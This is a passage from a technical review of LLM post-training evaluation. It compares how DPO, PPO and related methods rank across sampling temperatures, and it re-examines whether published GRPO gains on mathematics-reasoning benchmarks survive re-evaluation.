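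The volunteers saw no SFT or DPO summaries sampled at T = 1, so their judgments can't show how much worse those models would have done at that temperature. The samples are also small, and only PPO's collapse at T = 1 is beyond doubt. With 122 judgments, SFT's 43% has a 95% margin of about 9 points, so SFT could be tied with greedy PPO. DPO's 272 judgments cover only 150 pairs of summaries, and if each pair counts once, its 58% has a margin of about 8 points.

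The last two columns show that the ranking also depends on the judge's instructions. GPT-4 rated PPO above DPO when the prompt's only criterion was which summary covered the important points better, and DPO above PPO when the prompt also included concision. Rafailov and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4 rated long, repetitive summaries higher than people did, so they used the prompt that included concision for their main results.

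They then gave the two models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a kind of text that this training had not included. GPT-4 again compared the outputs with human-written summaries.

| Temperature | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

DPO leads in every combination of these settings, even with DPO at 0.25 and PPO at 0. This makes the ranking on news more secure than a single temperature would, but the range is narrow and ends well below the temperatures at which PPO collapsed on Reddit posts.

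Two other experiments in the paper provide limited evidence about temperature. In one, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They varied how strongly training was restrained across 22 runs and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing optimisers at the same distance from their starting point is sensible, but the researchers didn't vary the sampling temperature.

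The other experiment used Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) and Pythia-2.8B, another small open model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred responses, and its advantage stayed fairly stable across temperatures during training. But Rafailov and colleagues didn't train their own PPO model for this task. They downloaded another group's PPO checkpoint and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. DPO matched or beat the stand-in for PPO that they used instead, which generated 128 responses from an SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

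A PPO checkpoint that can't beat an untuned model reveals little about PPO as a method. The stand-in for PPO is a strong baseline, but its responses come from an SFT model, and there is no reason to expect temperature to affect it as it would a PPO model. The dialogue experiment is therefore evidence that DPO performs well, but it doesn't establish whether DPO or PPO ranks higher.

### Three later sweeps

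In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) started their summary experiments from the same GPT-J SFT checkpoint. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the win rate of ordinary DPO fell to 25%, while their own variant still won 54% at T = 1. They don't name the task where they give the 25% figure, but it comes right after their discussion of the Reddit summaries.

The variant changes β during training. For each batch of preference pairs, it sets

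β_batch = [1 + α(M̄ − M₀)]β₀

where β₀ is the usual fixed value, M̄ is the average gap in implied reward between the preferred and rejected responses in the batch, M₀ is a running average of that gap, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Batches with easily separated pairs get a larger β and so a more cautious update. The variant also drops 20% of the pairs in each batch, mostly those with unusual gaps, which may reflect labelling errors. On summaries, the filtering helped more than the changing β.

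Wu and colleagues did not test PPO, so their results don't rank it against DPO, but they do show that DPO can be very fragile. Compared with the 2023 run, their ordinary DPO run used a lower β (0.1 rather than 0.5), a different optimiser, half the learning rate and a GPT-4 prompt that did not ask for concision. The prompt can't explain the whole drop in score, because the DPO variant was evaluated with the same prompt and kept its score.

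The smaller β is an obvious possible cause, although in the formula for the optimal model a smaller β reduces sensitivity to temperature. A smaller β may also let DPO drift further from the reference model, including towards bad responses that never appear in the preference pairs. Sampling at T = 1 would expose these responses, but greedy decoding might not. This explanation is a guess, because neither team varied β and temperature together on this task.

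*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO got worse at summarizing Reddit posts as the temperature fell, the opposite of what Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023. DPO improved, as it had in the 2023 study. The 2025 paper compared DPO, PPO and two versions of a new method at temperatures of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.25. For the Reddit summaries, it used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o-mini judged the models' outputs against one another.

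Xu, Ye and colleagues suggest that PPO suffered because it had trained on samples drawn at T = 1. This fits the hypothesis that a PPO checkpoint does best near its training temperature, though they didn't test it by training a second PPO model at a lower temperature. A simpler possibility is that PPO's summaries stayed equally good or even improved, but its head-to-head win rate fell because its opponents improved more. The 2023 sweep avoided this problem by comparing PPO with fixed human-written summaries, so the two results for PPO conflict less than they appear to.

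On the HH dialogues, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Xu, Ye and colleagues found that DPO ranked above PPO at all three temperatures, and that the better version of their own method ranked above both. PPO was hard to train on this data because it tended to collapse into repeating high-reward tokens when the reward model was overconfident. The team used an early reward model and a low learning rate to keep it stable.

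In the most recent of these sweeps, from *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026), the order was reversed on the same dialogue dataset. The researchers trained open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters from two unnamed families, and a language model judged the results. TUR-DPO, their variant of DPO, adds a score for the structure of a response's reasoning and gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs.

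| Temperature | DPO | PPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64.9% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 63.8% | 66.9% | 66.8% |
| 0.9 | 61.2% | 64.0% | 65.1% |

PPO beats DPO at all four temperatures, by 2.8 to 3.1 points. All three methods do best at T = 0.5. From there to T = 0.9, DPO loses 4.3 points and PPO loses 4.5, so PPO doesn't show the sensitivity to temperature that set it apart in 2023. Only TUR-DPO and PPO change order, with TUR-DPO slightly behind at the first three temperatures and 1.1 points ahead at T = 0.9. With 2,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 2 points, so that reversal could be chance. PPO's lead over DPO is larger and more consistent, but the four rows reuse the same trained models, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

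Abas and colleagues also asked people to compare each method's responses with a strong language model's on 200 items per task. SFT won 58.2% of comparisons on dialogue, DPO 64.7% and PPO 67.9%. On short summaries, SFT won 55.9%, DPO 60.5% and PPO 63.7%. PPO ranked first and SFT last on both tasks, but the temperature sweep didn't include SFT, so we can't tell whether it would stay last at T = 0.3 or T = 0.9.

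| Sweep | Model | Data | Judge and opponent | Effect of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, T = 0 to 1 | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Reddit summaries | GPT-4, against human-written summaries | PPO falls steeply as T rises; DPO is much more stable |
| Wu and colleagues, T = 0 to 1 | GPT-J, same SFT checkpoint | Reddit summaries, apparently | GPT-4, against the dataset's preferred summaries | DPO falls to 25% at T = 1; no PPO |
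| Xu, Ye and colleagues, T = 0.25 to 1 | Pythia, 1 billion | Reddit summaries | GPT-4o-mini, models against one another | As T falls, DPO gains and PPO loses |
| Xu, Ye and colleagues, T = 0.25 to 1 | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | HH dialogues | GPT-4o-mini, models against one another | DPO stays above PPO |
| Abas and colleagues, T = 0.3 to 0.9 | Unnamed, 7 and 8 billion | HH dialogues | Unnamed language model | PPO stays above DPO; both peak at T = 0.5 |

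### Does robustness belong to the algorithm or the checkpoint?

The evidence that DPO makes models more robust to temperature than PPO is mixed. In the 2023 sweep, DPO lost less than PPO as the temperature rose, but in the 2026 sweep they lost almost the same amount. The two GPT-J experiments started from the same weights, yet one produced a DPO checkpoint that was fairly stable and the other produced one that collapsed.

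*β-DPO* provides the clearest evidence that robustness to temperature depends on the training recipe. Wu and colleagues kept the starting checkpoint, task and judge fixed, and raised the win rate at T = 1 from 25% to 54% by adjusting β and filtering the data. Both models were trained on preference pairs with the DPO loss, but we would reach opposite conclusions about DPO's robustness depending on which one we tested.

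The best temperature for PPO also varies. The GPT-J checkpoint did best at T = 0 and the one from Abas and colleagues at T = 0.5, while the Pythia checkpoint compared best with the other methods at T = 1. These models differ in size, data, reward model and KL penalty, any of which could change the best temperature. The training temperature could too, as the section on reversals explains.

However, DPO did better at low temperatures in both studies that compared it with PPO on Reddit summaries, even though the studies used different models and judges. This may be a general property of DPO, or it may be specific to summaries, where a cautious, predictable answer is often good. Summaries are a narrow test of open-ended writing, and in the 2026 HH sweep, DPO improved slightly as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 0.5.

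Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the checkpoint would require training several checkpoints per method, with different seeds and values of β, and testing them all at the same temperatures. If DPO checkpoints differed less from one another than from PPO checkpoints, we could attribute the robustness to the method. Abas and colleagues used three seeds per setting, which covers part of the random variation, but none of the four teams ran this full experiment. For now, a temperature sweep can support the claim that a particular DPO checkpoint is robust to temperature, but not that DPO is robust in general.

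### Rankings on five separate qualities

A win rate combines everything a judge likes into one number, so a model could become more varied and less concise at a higher temperature and keep the same win rate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), an EACL student workshop paper, scored five qualities separately at T = 0.1 and T = 1.0.

They started from one SFT checkpoint of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, and trained it with PPO, DPO and two methods related to DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model. The preference data mixed general instructions with safety examples.

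The judge was Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model. It compared each response with a reference answer on one quality at a time, and most scores are the share of responses that were at least as good as the reference:

- **Factuality** means a correct and complete answer.
- **Conciseness** means no unnecessary length or detail.
- **Safety** averages three measures, which cover harmful content, compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.
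- **Proactivity** means that a model that refuses a harmful request also offers guidance or a safe alternative.
- **Diversity** compares 16 responses to the same prompt and needs no judge.

Human annotators checked 1,920 of the responses and agreed with the judge on 98.4% of safety verdicts and 84.8% of proactivity verdicts.

The next table gives the scores on prompts from the same sources as the training data. In each cell, the first number is for T = 0.1 and the second for T = 1.0.

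| Quality | SFT | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.761 → 0.740 | 0.762 → 0.776 | 0.779 → 0.765 | 0.783 → 0.797 | 0.803 → 0.776 |
| Safety | 0.874 → 0.860 | 0.949 → 0.959 | 0.982 → 0.986 | 0.963 → 0.980 | 0.940 → 0.934 |
| Conciseness | 0.663 → 0.612 | 0.642 → 0.621 | 0.490 → 0.431 | 0.430 → 0.401 | 0.650 → 0.619 |
| Proactivity | 0.507 → 0.539 | 0.569 → 0.672 | 0.900 → 0.940 | 0.750 → 0.863 | 0.656 → 0.728 |
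| Diversity | 0.135 → 0.469 | 0.141 → 0.480 | 0.152 → 0.474 | 0.162 → 0.459 | 0.148 → 0.485 |

Janiak and colleagues list DPO's safety score at T = 1.0 as 0.966, which is probably a misprint. Their error rates and their differences between test sets both imply a score of about 0.986, which is used here. With 0.966, DPO would rank behind KTO.

Raising the temperature roughly tripled diversity for every method, a far larger change than in any other measure. Proactivity rose for every method, and conciseness fell. Factuality and safety changed by less than 3 points. The PPO checkpoint showed no sign of the collapse seen in GPT-J at T = 1, which also suggests that the collapse was not a general feature of PPO.

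#### Factuality and conciseness

DPO scores higher than PPO on factuality at T = 0.1 but lower at T = 1.0. With about 1,000 test prompts, each score has a margin of error of 2.6 points, and both gaps are smaller than that. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that temperature affects this ranking or that either model is more factual.

DPO also beat PPO at both temperatures on two further sets of instructions from outside the training data. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, DPO's lead grew from 4.5 points at T = 0.1 to 7.3 at T = 1.0, because its score rose while PPO's stayed at 0.589. On a set of multi-step instructions, the lead grew from 8.2 points to 9.6. Someone choosing between these two checkpoints for factual answers would learn more from testing them on unfamiliar prompts than from varying the temperature.

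On conciseness, SFT and PPO swap ranks on the familiar prompts between T = 0.1 and T = 1.0, again with small margins. DPO and KTO score far lower at both temperatures because they write longer answers. That length helps DPO on proactivity, where an extra sentence of guidance raises its score. The difference in length therefore partly explains both rankings, and it persists at T = 1.0.

#### Safety

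Once the misprint is corrected, the safety ranking is the same at both temperatures on all three test sets. On the familiar prompts, the ranking is DPO, KTO, PPO, ORPO, SFT. The gaps between methods are much wider on the two sets of harmful requests from other sources.

| Test set | SFT | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.603 → 0.602 | 0.857 → 0.862 | 0.905 → 0.917 | 0.785 → 0.803 | 0.731 → 0.712 |
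| DataAdvisor | 0.386 → 0.388 | 0.995 → 0.984 | 0.982 → 0.980 | 0.753 → 0.773 | 0.665 → 0.694 |

At every temperature tested, DPO has the best safety score on BeaverTails, and PPO has the best on DataAdvisor by a narrow margin. Changing the temperature moves no score in the table by more than 3 points, while some methods are nearly 60 points apart, so it was unlikely to change the ranking.

SFT's last place mostly reflects a lack of safety data. Its checkpoint was trained only on general instructions, while the PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO models also trained on safety data. An SFT model trained on good refusals might rank differently. The comparison among the other four is fairer because they shared a starting checkpoint and a dataset. All these scores are averages over many prompts, so a stable average can hide individual prompts on which a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. The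 section on noise discusses this problem.

#### Diversity

Diversity is the only quality for which temperature changes the whole ranking. On the familiar prompts, KTO is the most diverse method at T = 0.1 and the least diverse at T = 1.0, while PPO goes from less diverse than DPO to more diverse. But the most and least diverse methods differ by less than 0.03 at either temperature, whereas raising the temperature adds about 0.3 to each method's diversity.

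KTO falls because the published score on these prompts averages two measures, one for differences in meaning and one for variety in wording. At T = 0.1, KTO, SFT and DPO all score 0.069 on meaning, and KTO leads because its wording varies more. At T = 1.0, its wording is about as varied as the other methods', but it scores only 0.216 on meaning, while they score between 0.246 and 0.264. KTO's responses thus used different words to make more similar points, which showed only when the temperature was high enough for the other models' responses to differ in meaning.

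The diversity ranking of SFT and DPO also reverses with temperature. On both sets of unfamiliar instructions, DPO's outputs are more diverse than SFT's at T = 0.1 and less diverse at T = 1.0.

| Test set | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.173 → 0.536 | 0.199 → 0.522 |
| Multi-step instructions | 0.204 → 0.498 | 0.231 → 0.490 |

DPO's effect on diversity therefore depends on temperature for these checkpoints. It reduces diversity slightly at T = 1.0 and increases it at T = 0.1. The differences at T = 1.0 are no more than 0.014 and come without error margins, so it is also fair to read the methods as about equally diverse there. For any of these models, raising the temperature would increase diversity far more than switching methods.

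Varied responses are also useful when a system can select among them. Janiak and colleagues also tested a system that draws 16 responses from the SFT model and keeps the one that PPO's reward model scores highest. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model alone complied with about 91% of harmful requests at both temperatures, while the 16-response system complied with 88% at T = 0.1 and 74% at T = 1.0. At the low temperature the 16 responses are nearly alike, so selecting among them makes little difference, while at the high temperature they are more likely to include a refusal.

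## Do GRPO's gains on reasoning benchmarks survive re-evaluation?

GRPO drew attention for its results on competition mathematics. Several well-known gains there shrank or vanished when other researchers re-ran the models, even though checkable answers should make rankings more reliable than they are for summaries or dialogues. The gains that held up came mostly from longer training runs.

### The settings behind the published scores

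Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, collected the settings that developers had used to score their models on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. These are some of them:

| Model | Training | Temperature | Top-p | Output limit (tokens) | Samples per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | SFT | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
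| OpenThinker-32B | SFT | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| s1.1 | SFT | 0 | not stated | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMO | SFT | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| Open-RS | Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 32 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

The developers also used seven different public evaluation programs, and some wrote their own. Comparing LIMO with DeepScaleR from their papers means comparing one greedy run with an average of 16 samples at T = 0.6. Some differences have a good reason. For example, Oat-Zero and LIMR build on Qwen2.5-Math, which can't handle long outputs.

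### How far each setting moves a score

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested nine small models, five trained with reinforcement learning and four with SFT, varying one condition at a time. They ran the models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 competition problems) and MATH-500 (500 easier problems).

| What they varied | Range | Largest change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1, with top-p = 0.9 | 15 points |
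| Top-p | 0 to 1, with T = 0.8 | 8 points |
| Random seed | 20 seeds | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation program | lighteval or evalchemy | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

The temperature and top-p figures are averages over several seeds, so luck in a single run can't explain them. Accuracy generally peaked at higher temperatures, but scores also varied more from run to run. This fits the finding by Roush and colleagues that greedy decoding hurts long reasoning.

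The seed has a large effect on scores because the tests have few questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. Averaging at least ten runs removes most of this variation, but the differences between clusters remained even after averaging over several seeds.

R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both evaluation programs, but s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe such differences as generally 1 to 2 points, but the gap for s1.1-7B is 4.5 points.

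The output limit and the chat template also affect some models more than others. A lower output limit lowers scores most on hard problems, which need long reasoning. Leaving out the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) lowers the scores of instruction-tuned models, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math can do better without it. Using the same prompt format for every model can therefore favour some models over others.

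### The re-run

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-scored the released models on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same evaluation program and type of GPU for all of them. They tuned temperature and top-p for each model, which a later section examines. They ran the AIME and AMC tests ten times and the others three times. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
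|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B, then GRPO | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B, then GRPO | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then Dr. GRPO | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
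| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| Open Reasoner Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-7B, then PPO | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen's own post-training | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then SFT | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but these almost disappeared in the re-evaluation. DeepScaleR, which started from the same checkpoint, still gained about 8 points on each of the two AIME tests.

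The paper's opening figure shows that the reported improvements fall within the range of scores R1-Distill-1.5B gets in separate runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues infer that these methods don't significantly beat it. That test is too strict. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, so seed noise can't easily explain DeepScaleR's 8-point lead, even though the ± ranges overlap. Hochlehnert and colleagues accept this gain as real and call it the only robust one among the models built on R1-Distill-1.5B. However, FastCuRL, which they class as overfitted, scored slightly higher than DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks.

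Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when it started from a base model. On MATH-500, Oat-Zero scored 15 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Open Reasoner Zero scored 19 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's own instruct models usually do as well or better, which Hochlehnert and colleagues count against reinforcement learning. But the Qwen team also used GRPO to train those instruct models, so their scores don't show that instruction tuning works better without it.

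The evidence of overfitting is also mixed. AIME 2025 came out after developers had already been tuning their recipes on AIME 2024. Oat-Zero gained 7 points on the 2024 test and none on the 2025 test, which is consistent with overfitting. But DeepScaleR gained nearly as much on the 2025 test (8.0 points) as on the 2024 test (8.3), and so did Open Reasoner Zero (15.7 and 16.4).

### Does SFT generalise better?

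Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. Their best example is OpenThinker-7B, which beat the model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 18 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025.

The SFT and RL models in this comparison differ in more than their training method. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from step-by-step solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, while Oat-Zero and Open Reasoner Zero learned from their own attempts, without a teacher model. The SFT models also started from instruct models, and the RL models from base models. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so some of what the SFT models learned from it came from RL. OpenThinker's scores are good evidence that imitating a stronger model works, but they don't isolate the effect of SFT.

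The SFT group has other problems. It includes Eurus2 Prime, although the paper Hochlehnert and colleagues cite for that model is about reinforcement learning. OpenThinker2 scored much higher than its predecessor, OpenThinker, on AIME, but lower on MATH-500 (81.6%, down from 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9%, down from 55.6%). Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute these drops to overfitting through the choice of training data, and overfitting is also the fault they find in reinforcement learning.

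In a more controlled test, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems with either GRPO or SFT, then measured both versions on twelve reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics. GRPO raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem matched GRPO at mathematics but did worse on the other benchmarks, especially when the responses came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, rather than from the GRPO-trained model.

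However, GRPO had trained on eight responses per problem, so Hou and colleagues gave SFT more data. With as many correct responses as GRPO had generated, about 39,000, SFT came close to GRPO outside mathematics. When they added about 98,000 incorrect responses to match GRPO's total, SFT matched GRPO's performance. They suggest that incorrect responses still contain useful reasoning steps. With the same amount of data, SFT on a mixture of 90% responses from the GRPO model and 10% from Qwen3-14B outperformed GRPO.

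With the same loss, SFT generalised worse than, as well as, or better than GRPO, depending on the training data. The data mixture with which SFT beat GRPO doesn't remove the need for GRPO, though, because a GRPO-trained model has to generate most of it.

Some of the gap may also come from how the evaluation program extracts answers. On MMLU-Pro, the GRPO model scored 45.7%, the base model 9.2%, and the SFT model trained on Qwen3-14B's responses 1.1%. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so 1.1% suggests that the program rarely found the model's answers. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for 3.7 points of the gap in average score between the GRPO model and this SFT model.

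Another controlled study, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), compares reinforcement learning with SFT on checkpoints from partway through pretraining. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, reinforcement learning preserved the models' general abilities, while SFT degraded them. Together with Hou and colleagues' results, this leaves little support for a general rule that SFT generalises better.

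### Underreported baselines

A gain can also look too large because the starting model's score is reported too low. In their 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers, including work on training with a single example and on rewarding a model for its own confidence. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model that was well below Qwen's official figure or the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in those other evaluations.

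Their first case is a paper called *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 even with useless rewards. Correct rewards added 28.8 points, random ones 21.4, and rewards for correct formatting alone 16.4. The paper put the starting model at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. If the trained models' scores stay the same, the higher baseline changes the gains considerably:

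| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 78% | 28.8 | about 13.5 |
| Random | about 70% | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Formatting only | about 65% | 16.4 | about 1 |

Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, answer parsing and sampling temperatures could produce much of the improvement that these papers credit to training. They acknowledge that some of Qwen's official scores come from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models didn't get, but they argue that if training improves reasoning, it should at least beat a method as simple as adding examples to the prompt.

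A reader objected in the comments that a better evaluation set-up might also raise the trained models' scores. If it added 15 points to every model, the gains would remain intact. Scoring the original and trained models in the same set-up would test this. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew the papers had not released their trained checkpoints. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, which does not mean the claims are false.

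The re-run by Hochlehnert and colleagues partly answers this, because it includes other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500, Oat-Zero scored 79.4% and SimpleRL-Zoo scored 76.9%, against 64.3% for the starting model. Both trained models scored close to the 78% that *Spurious Rewards* reported for correct rewards, so a better set-up probably wouldn't have added another 15 points to that model. Correct rewards therefore seem to produce a real gain of 13 to 15 points, about half the gain reported. No comparable re-run exists for the random rewards.

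Lyu (2026) tested this directly on other released models in *Same Answer, New Box*. Lyu generated answers from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair consisting of a starting model and the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The same answers were then scored with two kinds of extractor, the part of an evaluation program that finds the final answer in a response. Many extractors look first, or only, for a box, the formatting command that mathematics models put around a final answer. In one example, the starting model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but a box-only extractor credited only the trained model.

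On three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with public extractors but 4.0 with Lyu's extractor, which picks up any clearly stated answer, boxed or not. The difference is 82% of the reported gain, or 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead. Reading the answers more accurately on these benchmarks raised the starting models' scores much more than the trained models'.

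The result does not hold in every case. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both models in a pair boxed nearly all their readable answers, and box-only extractors gave almost the same gain as Lyu's. In a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, formatting explained almost none of the gain. Low baselines in mathematics may therefore be due more to prompts or decoding settings than to answer extraction.

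### Sampling budgets and unanswered questions

The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should treat reasoning gains as provisional until they have ruled out several measurement errors.

One possible source of an apparent gain is budget mismatch, in which the trained model gets more attempts than its baseline. Comparing the trained model's pass@5 with the baseline's pass@1 can show a gain even when the two perform equally well. Averaging pass@1 over 64 samples does not have this effect, because it only reduces noise in the estimate, although Tu and colleagues list both practices under sampling budgets.

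Another is attempt inflation. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions, gets 100 right and declines the rest. After training, it answers all 1,000, getting the same 100 right plus 50 lucky guesses on the questions it used to decline. Its overall accuracy rises from 10% to 15%, although it does no better on the questions it was already answering. It also gives 850 wrong answers instead of 400.

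To separate these effects, Tu and colleagues counted unanswered factual questions and measured accuracy on the questions that all the compared models had attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement-learning model, 32B | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
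| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 81 | 34.6% |

In the 32B group, SFT on reasoning traces already accounts for nearly all of the drop in unanswered questions, so attempt inflation is a risk for SFT as well as GRPO. A model that attempts more questions may also have really improved. DeepSeek-R1 attempted more questions than DeepSeek-V3 and was also more accurate on the questions both models attempted.

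Tu and colleagues also tested whether the benchmarks were in models' training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem and had it continue the text. It reached the correct answer for 58% of MATH-500 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. Many MATH-500 problems were probably in the model's pretraining data, so gains on MATH-500 are weaker evidence of new reasoning ability than gains on recent problems.

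### Later and longer training runs

When Tu and colleagues re-scored published models with 32 samples per problem and one answer checker, most of the headline AIME 2024 scores fell. Open-RS3 dropped from 46.7% to 30.9%, STILL-3 from 39.3% to 31.5%, and DeepScaleR from 43.1% to 38.5%. These drops measure how far the published scores depended on the original set-up. To see what GRPO added, the trained models have to be compared with their starting points in the new set-up:

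| Starting model | GRPO model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 31.2 → 30.9 | 24.1 → 24.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | STILL-3 | 31.2 → 31.5 | 24.1 → 25.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 31.2 → 38.5 | 24.1 → 30.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Skywork-OR1-7B | 53.2 → 66.9 | 39.0 → 51.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 53.2 → 65.8 | 39.0 → 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-14B | AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 67.8 → 77.3 | 48.3 → 66.0 |

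The first three rows match what Hochlehnert and colleagues found for Open-RS3 and DeepScaleR. The last three are evidence against their wider conclusion that GRPO adds little to a model that has already learned from reasoning traces. The models in those three rows gained 8 to 18 points, and AceReason-Nemotron-14B gained more on the newer test, whereas overfitting to AIME 2024 would have produced a larger gain on AIME 2024.

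Training length may explain some of the difference. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) lists 50 training steps for Open-RS3 and about 210 for STILL-3, compared with 1,320 for Skywork-OR1-7B and about 1,750 for DeepScaleR. The models also differ in data and other settings, so the comparison can't show that length was the cause.

Yang also re-scored 20 released models against their starting points on 300 physics problems, with eight answers per problem at T = 0.6. Few of the models had trained on much physics, so this tests whether gains from mathematics transfer. Yang split each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing comes from reaching an answer before the output limit, reliability comes from being right more often once finished, and a small remainder comes from problems that only one of the two models can solve. The rows below use the output limit from each model's training and give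 changes in percentage points.

| Model | Output limit | Answers finished | From finishing | From reliability | Total change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 4k | 21% → 21% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 (−0.7 to 1.4) |
| ProRL v2 | 8k | 45% → 99% | 20.3 | −2.6 | 17.8 (14.6 to 21.1) |
| DeepScaleR | 24k | 94% → 98% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |
| STILL-3 | 28k | 95% → 97% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 (1.4 to 4.7) |
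| Skywork-OR1-7B | 32k | 99% → 96% | −0.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 (2.9 to 7.4) |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 32k | 99% → 100% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 (0.5 to 5.0) |

ProRL v2, trained with a relative of GRPO, has by far the largest gain, and all of it comes from finishing more often within 8,000 tokens. A starting model can often close such a gap if the token limit is raised. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the starting models at a limit of 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models averaged 68% on these problems and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

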